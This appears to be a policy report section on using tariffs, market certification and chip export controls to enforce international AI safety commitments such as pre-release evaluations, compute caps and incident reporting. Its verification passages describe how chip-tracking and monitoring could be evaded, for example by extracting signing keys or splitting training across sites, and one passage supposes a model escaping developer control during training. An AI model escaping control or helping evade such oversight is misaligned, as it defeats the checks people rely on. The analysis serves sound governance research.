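The United States could still treat the promise on digital barriers as one of the commitments that decide whether EU goods face a tariff of 15 or 20 percent. European carmakers would then have a reason to oppose strict enforcement of the AI Act. Unlike smaller countries, the EU can retaliate under its 2023 law against economic coercion, which allows it to restrict American services, but its members would have to agree to risk a wider trade war.

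### The 2026 review of the USMCA

The USMCA was the obvious place to add an AI mechanism in 2026, because the agreement's mandatory six-year review was due. On 1 July Canada and Mexico were ready to extend it for 16 years, but the United States refused to renew it in its current form. The agreement stays in force until 2036 with annual reviews, and any member can leave on six months' notice. The United States has not given notice, according to National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026).

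AI does not appear to have been a significant subject. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer referred to the agreement's "shortcomings" and to trade deficits. National Law Review expects later talks to focus on issues such as car parts, Chinese inputs, semiconductors and labour enforcement, and does not list AI. The digital chapter did attract some attention. FreightWaves' *USMCA enters uncertain future after U.S. rejects automatic renewal* (2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, argued that the chapter helped the three countries compete with China in emerging technologies.

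Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) suggests that the United States could use the annual reviews to demand concessions on digital trade. Canada, which signed the Paris Call and has its own AI safety institute, could also use them to propose cooperation on testing AI. But Canada has more urgent requests while the agreement's future is uncertain, including relief from American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

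### The sample commitment backed by tariffs

The United States, Canada and Mexico could add the sample commitment to the USMCA as an annex with its own rapid-response procedure. The annex would bind the United States and cover models that companies offer in Canada and Mexico. A union, customer or employee could report that a developer had released a model above the threshold without an evaluation. The developer's government would then have a few weeks to produce the evaluator's report.

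A case over whether a model was evaluated should be simpler than a labour case, since the evaluation either took place or did not. The parties would more likely dispute whether the evaluator was independent and whether training had passed 10^26 operations. While the case was open, the complaining government could stop its own agencies from buying the model, much as the United States stops settling duties on a factory's goods during a labour case. If a panel found a breach, that government could order cloud companies to withdraw the model until someone had evaluated it. But Canada and Mexico are small markets for an American developer, and the United States might answer any penalty with tariffs.

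A reciprocal trade agreement would be much easier for the United States to accept, because the partner would make most of the promises. Malaysia, for example, could agree to keep unevaluated models out of its data centres and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The United States would decide whether Malaysia had complied, and could charge the higher tariff if it had not. American developers could still release unevaluated models from data centres at home.

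The penalty would also be large and poorly targeted. Malaysia exported goods worth about 233 billion ringgit to the United States in 2025, according to Malay Mail. An extra tariff of seven percentage points on all of them would come to about 16 billion ringgit a year, although exemptions would reduce this. Much of the burden would fall on makers of rubber gloves and palm oil, who have no influence over AI companies. The labour mechanism avoids this by penalising only the factory responsible.

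Neither version suits the 72-hour report well, because the threat of tariffs gives governments a reason not to report incidents. Countries could reduce this problem under either version by penalising only a failure to report and promising not to use a report's contents as grounds for tariffs. Such a promise would offer little protection under Malaysia's agreement, because the United States may impose new tariffs whenever its own law allows.

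## Proposals to tie market and chip access to AI safety rules

Several researchers have designed agreements in which members could enforce AI safety rules by closing their markets to countries that do not follow them, or by no longer selling those countries advanced chips. Unlike the American tariff deals, these agreements would hold every member to the same rules. No government has adopted one. The designs would put most pressure on countries that need foreign chips and customers, and much less on the United States and China.

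### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries rather than developers. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The IAIO agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI with national regulators, companies and researchers.
2. Each country writes the standards into its law and supervises its own developers. A country without enough experts can ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.
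3. The IAIO examines the law and the country's ability to enforce it, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips and other inputs to them.

Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a developer would need a licence to train a model using more than about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the sample commitment. Before training began, the developer would have to describe the data, hardware and training method to its regulator. Companies that train large models and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences of their own. A data centre that served an unlicensed developer could lose its licence.

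Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well governments apply them, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The American aviation regulator judges whether other countries meet the ICAO standards, and can stop a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. Even a careful airline can lose its American routes because its home regulator is weak, so it has a reason to press its government for better supervision.

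Certifying countries also helps protect developers' secrets, because the home regulator would examine the developer and the IAIO would examine only the regulator. However, a government could pass good laws and enforce them loosely to help its leading company, so the IAIO would assess results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force's reviewers do. It might also keep its own record of where AI chips are.

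The strongest version of the plan makes the trade ban a condition of certification, so a certified country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Governments usually have to agree before they punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave the cost to the others. Under this plan, members would instead have to coordinate to avoid imposing the penalty.

This could backfire if a large member left. If the United States gave up its certificate, Canada would have to stop importing products that rely on American AI or give up its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, this could lead others to leave in turn, or force the members back to a version in which the trade ban is optional.

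### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) relies on access to chips rather than markets. He proposes an International AI Agency (IAIA), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would develop safety standards, monitor compliance and help other countries benefit from AI. The IAIA would monitor individual companies and data centres, while the IAIO would mainly assess governments, which Belfield sees as a difference of degree.

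The agency could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits. It would begin by comparing what companies publish with what evaluators find, then try remote monitoring, and only later inspect data centres. Belfield warns that inspections are a long-term goal. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after governments founded it.

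The penalty would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the IAIA had not found compliant. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar rule, under which members may supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if the material is subject to inspection. A country that began to comply with the IAIA's standards could buy chips again.

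To enforce the agreement, members would need to know where the chips are. Belfield proposes giving each chip a unique number and recording every transfer in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). If a chip turned up in the wrong country, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would also check sites at random. A smuggler would need thousands of chips for a frontier model, so these checks would probably find some of them.

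Belfield gives several reasons for choosing chips. Companies in the United States and a few of its partners control the hardest steps in making them, so the agreement needs few founding members. The chips are hard to stockpile because a new generation soon makes the old one uncompetitive. They are also a tiny share of all chips, so most buyers would notice no change. Once several countries regulated frontier AI, they would not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracted developers with lax rules.

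He acknowledges that his case depends on frontier developers continuing to need more computing power. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model on a few thousand older chips, withholding new ones would achieve little. An embargo also leaves a country with the chips it already has, which can keep running existing models for years.

Belfield also expected American chip controls on China to last because both Democrats and Republicans supported them. But the US government has since reopened H200 sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds. If China can buy chips, it has less reason to accept safety rules to get them.

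### Treaties that halt or cap development

The IAIO and the IAIA would both let companies build more capable models under supervision, but other proposals would stop them. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) calls for a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 operations, about the amount used to train ChatGPT at the time. Only a single multinational laboratory could exceed this cap. Companies developing models between a lower threshold and the cap would have to show that each model was safe before they developed it. Governments would also build a system for halting AI development in an emergency and test it in regular drills.

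In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, drafted a similar treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft caps the computing power that developers may use for training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a compute cap would not stop AI from advancing, because developers would still improve their data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues therefore also prohibit some kinds of research.

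The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include an established consensus that there are working methods for controlling superhuman AI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scholefield and colleagues propose something less drastic, a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable.

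A cap addresses dangers that a test before release would miss, such as a model escaping its developer's control during training. But a cap is much harder to enforce, because a country that secretly breaks it could overtake everyone who respects it, while a country that skips a test gains only a little time.

### What climate and ozone policy suggest

In a 2015 paper, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to stop countries from free-riding, or benefiting from other countries' emission cuts without making their own. Its members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a single tariff rate on all imports from non-members.

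Nordhaus modelled 15 regions of the world and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no effective club held together. With a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, a tariff of about 2 percent brought in nearly all the regions. At 100 dollars a tonne, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in all of them. A small penalty can thus support a modest commitment but not an expensive one, which for AI favours a duty to test models over a cap on training them.

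The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how trade restrictions work in practice. From 1990 its members could not import ozone-damaging chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Countries outside the protocol were exempt if they could prove that they met its limits.

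The protocol eventually gained every UN member. South Korea joined in 1992, and researchers often attribute its decision partly to the trade restrictions. Countries also had other incentives to join, since rich members paid for developing countries to switch to other chemicals and manufacturers had already found substitutes. An AI agreement would probably also have to offer something to countries that have little to lose. The proposals by Trager and colleagues and by Belfield both include help with access to AI.

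A 1993 decision under the Montreal Protocol counts against the IAIO's import ban. The protocol's members concluded that it was not feasible to restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. Customs officers would have the same difficulty with a car whose designers had consulted an uncertified AI model. The IAIO's members could more easily ban uncertified models themselves, online services that run on them, and products with one built in.

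### When it pays to comply

The basic condition for deterring a breach is short:

q × L > G

Here q is the probability that the other members detect the breach, L is what the country loses if they cut off its access, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. The left side is the expected loss. A government that weighs only these three things will comply if the expected loss exceeds the gain.

Suppose a country would gain $40 billion by breaking a rule, but would lose $100 billion if it were caught and cut off from chips and markets. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the expected loss is $30 billion, so the country breaks the rule. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is $50 billion, so it complies. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 0.4. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the gain, the loss or the chance of detection for frontier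 AI.

The condition assumes that the other members will carry out their threat, but the penalty hurts them too. An export ban deprives chip companies of customers, and those companies will lobby against it. If r is the probability that members impose the penalty once they have detected a breach, the condition becomes q × r × L > G. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.7, the expected loss falls from 50 to 35 billion dollars. That no longer exceeds the gain, so the country breaks the rule.

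Nordhaus's tariff is easier to impose because a modest tariff brings in revenue and foreign exporters may bear part of the cost. Requiring IAIO members to enforce the trade ban to keep their own certificates is another way to raise r.

The condition fails if a government believes that the first country to build a far more powerful AI system will gain decisive military or economic power. If it values that power at 1,000 billion dollars, a penalty of 100 billion will not deter it even if detection is certain. It may also expect to escape the penalty, since a country with such a lead might no longer need foreign chips. A government that suspects a rival of cheating may also break the rule to avoid coming second.

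Members could solve this problem only by stopping a forbidden training run before it finished, not by raising the penalty. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop working unless they regularly received a signed permission, and chips that would start a large training run only after several governments had approved it. Both would take years to develop, and a government would be reluctant to let foreigners switch off its computers.

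Beliefs about danger can also reduce G. A government that expects a rushed system to escape its control has little to gain from building it first. Finke assumes that the members of a treaty would take the risk from AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. A cap is much easier to sustain under that assumption, which is far from current American policy.

### How members could detect a breach

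In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries such as the United States and China might check each other's compliance. They assume the violator is a well-resourced government, not just a careless company. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards because secret data centres may be hard to find.

| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is |
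|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips that leave a declared data centre | Possible now, if the host country lets inspectors in |
| Chips report their location | Chips that someone has moved to another region | Needs stronger protection against tampering |
| Inspectors repeat part of a data centre's declared work | False records of what the chips were doing | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
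| Sealed processors monitor the chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Developers could perhaps design and test one version in under two years |
| Secure software runs the evaluation | A developer that submits a different model from the one it uses | Basic versions are close, but a hostile state might defeat them |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of breach, including secret projects | Other fields already use them |

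A chip would report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. The longer the answer takes, the farther away the chip may be. The chip would sign its answer with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for. A data centre's operator could keep records of its work and let inspectors verify enough of them to show that the unverified computing time is too little for a forbidden training run. As noted in the section on Pax Silica, training a model with 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose a data centre has 40,000 of these chips and can account for 90 percent of their time. The unverified time is equivalent to 4,000 chips running continuously, which would need about two years to train the same model. But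 ten such data centres working together could finish in under three months.

Training a model across many sites is therefore one of the main problems for verification. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They also suggest restricting the data links between groups of chips, so that each group can run a model for users but cannot easily be combined with the others to train one. This would require physical access to the site but only small changes to existing technology.

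Combining several imperfect verification methods makes a breach more likely to be caught. If two independent methods each have a 0.3 chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. In the example above, adding the second method would be enough to make the country comply. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues similarly describes six largely independent layers of verification. Some rely on security features inside the chips, some on devices attached to the chips, and some on people, such as whistleblowers.

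However, layers that depend on the same information can fail together. If a country hides chips from the register, location reports, monitoring processors and inspections of declared data centres will all miss them. An employee or a foreign intelligence service might still find them. This is a good reason to set up whistleblower programmes early, even though they are less sophisticated than the other methods.

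Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's report need years of research before anyone can use them. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could still verify many agreements soon by allowing more physical access, because on-site inspectors can often do the work of devices that do not exist yet. But the governments that trust each other least have the greatest need for inspections and are also the least likely to allow them.

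### How a country leaves

Under most treaties, a country that wants to break a rule can withdraw first and avoid any penalty. Under the certification plan or the Secure Chips Agreement, leaving would have much the same consequences as a breach, because members restrict trade with everyone who does not meet the standards. A country could still stockpile chips before giving notice.

Finke examined the exit terms of a range of arms control and environmental treaties. None of them lists specific conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with a party that wants to leave early, and the notice it must give varies widely:

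| Treaty | Notice period |
|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| START (US and Soviet nuclear weapons) | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years |

Arms control treaties made after the Second World War have an "extraordinary events" withdrawal clause like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, and each party judges for itself whether the clause applies. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states. The Washington Naval Treaty did not require a reason for leaving. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty's limits on warships ended two years later.

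For a treaty that caps computing power, Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. He imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the data centre was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

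Four months is a short notice period, longer than only 28 percent of those in the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It protects members against outsiders but less well against each other. A member could secretly plan a large training run, give notice and start the run on the day its obligations ended. The other members would have four months to negotiate, stop chip deliveries to it or prepare to leave themselves. They would be safer if, throughout the notice period, inspections continued and the departing member could not buy more chips.

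Finke also wants the whole treaty to expire after five years unless the members decide otherwise. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely exceed the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. An expiry date may make governments more willing to sign. But developers could spend the last year preparing for a race, especially if they did not expect an extension.

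### Penalising the leading countries

The countries with the most advanced developers are the hardest to penalise. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and have a huge market at home. The other members of a chip agreement could threaten to withhold Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips, but doing so would be very risky for them. Belfield thinks American allies could use their chips, talent and energy, which the United States needs, as leverage to gain a place in a joint AI project. But he considers their alternative, a project without the United States, less credible because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China.

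China already has limited access to the best chips, so a threat to withhold them would put less pressure on it than on, say, the United Arab Emirates. Belfield replies to the charge of hostility towards China by pointing out that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access as a reward for compliance. But he expects the IAIA to consist of American allies without China, partly because they fear Chinese espionage. If China could not join, it could not earn that reward.

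Trager and colleagues' proposal relies more on countries' self-interest. They argue that leading countries want AI to be safe and want to sell it abroad, and that common standards would mean their companies didn't have to adapt products to each market. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

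These replies explain why a leading country might join, but not what would happen if it later broke the rules. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The trade penalties would therefore be most useful for spreading standards that the leading countries had already accepted. Spreading those standards would still help, because it would keep developers from moving to countries with weaker rules.

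### Whether trade law allows the penalty

A ban on imports from uncertified countries would treat similar products differently based on their origin, which WTO rules normally forbid. A ban on chip exports could also break WTO rules. Trager and colleagues respond that the rules allow measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They also cite the security exception.

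An older trade dispute partly supports these proposals. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it. The American government had expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then agreed to certify programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

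An organisation that was open to every country and judged how well each country's rules worked would therefore have a reasonable defence, and a much stronger one than a club that refused to certify China whatever laws it adopted. Nordhaus thought governments would have to change trade law to allow a climate club. They might have to do the same for AI if they wanted to penalise a country's unrelated exports, because a tariff on its cars or clothing would not directly keep dangerous AI out.

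### The risk of a rival group

Countries excluded from a club could trade with each other instead. In the example above, losing access would cost a country 100 billion dollars. If a rival group could supply chips and customers worth 60 billion, the loss would fall to 40 billion. That is no more than the gain from breaking the rule, so the penalty would not deter the country even if detection were certain.

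China has already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Ludovika, a Hungarian university site, WAICO aims to be open to all countries that accept its founding document. Ludovika also noted that the document was not yet public, so the conditions for joining were hard to assess. WAICO's purpose is not to evade safety rules, but a country that failed an American-led certification might find it more welcoming, particularly if China also offered chips.

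In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting the regime with a few major countries and using trade to attract the rest. The full report adds that a small club could have stricter rules of its own alongside a modest global standard. A small group could agree faster and share secrets more freely, but countries that had no part in writing the rules might see them as illegitimate. To make a rival group less attractive, the founders could publish the standards, give outsiders a say in revising them and certify any country that met them, including China.

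Belfield accepts that his agreement could also seem unfair, because only some countries would be allowed to have the most advanced chips. He recognises that it would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production too. He replies that existing export controls already have these effects. This argument was more persuasive in 2024, because the United States has since loosened some controls and tightened others, so governments cannot treat them as a fixed starting point.

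### The sample commitment under these proposals

The sample commitment could become one of the standards for certification or for buying chips. It would need few changes, since both proposals already assume that governments will have large models evaluated.

| | Certification by the IAIO | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Certified countries, which then bind their developers by law | Its members, and countries that want to buy advanced chips from them |
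| What does it cover? | Civilian models above the threshold | Training above the threshold, mainly on advanced chips |
| Who checks? | National regulators, which the IAIO assesses | The IAIA, through reports, remote monitoring and perhaps inspections |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of certification and of trade in AI | No more advanced chips |
| How does a party leave? | By giving notice, after which it loses the same trade | By giving notice, after which it can no longer buy the chips |

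Each country would choose its own evaluators for the independent test, and the IAIO would check that they were competent and had no conflicts of interest. Countries would enforce the clause against unevaluated releases through national law. A regulator could withdraw the developer's licence or order data centres to stop running the model. If the regulator did nothing, the IAIO could report the country, but only after the release.

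The 72-hour report would fit better in the IAIO than in a chip agreement, because Trager and colleagues already want the organisation to collect and share information on new risks. The reporting requirement could follow ICAO's rules, which require a country where an aircraft crashes to notify the other countries concerned with as little delay as possible. To encourage honest reports of AI incidents, the IAIO could count a late report, but not the incident itself, against a country's certification.

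Other countries would usually notice the release of an unevaluated model, and a country gains much less by skipping a test than by breaking a cap. Suppose skipping the test is worth 2 billion dollars to a country, and the chance of detection is 0.9. Hardly anyone would expect the members to cut off a country's chips over one missed evaluation. If a cutoff would cost the country 100 billion, but the chance that members would impose it after detecting the violation is 0.01, the expected loss is only 0.9 billion, and the country skips the test. If they would impose a 5 billion penalty with a probability of 0.8, the expected loss is 3.6 billion, and the country has the model tested. The members could begin with a public warning, then delay some chip deliveries, and withdraw certification only from a government that repeatedly let its developers ignore the rule.
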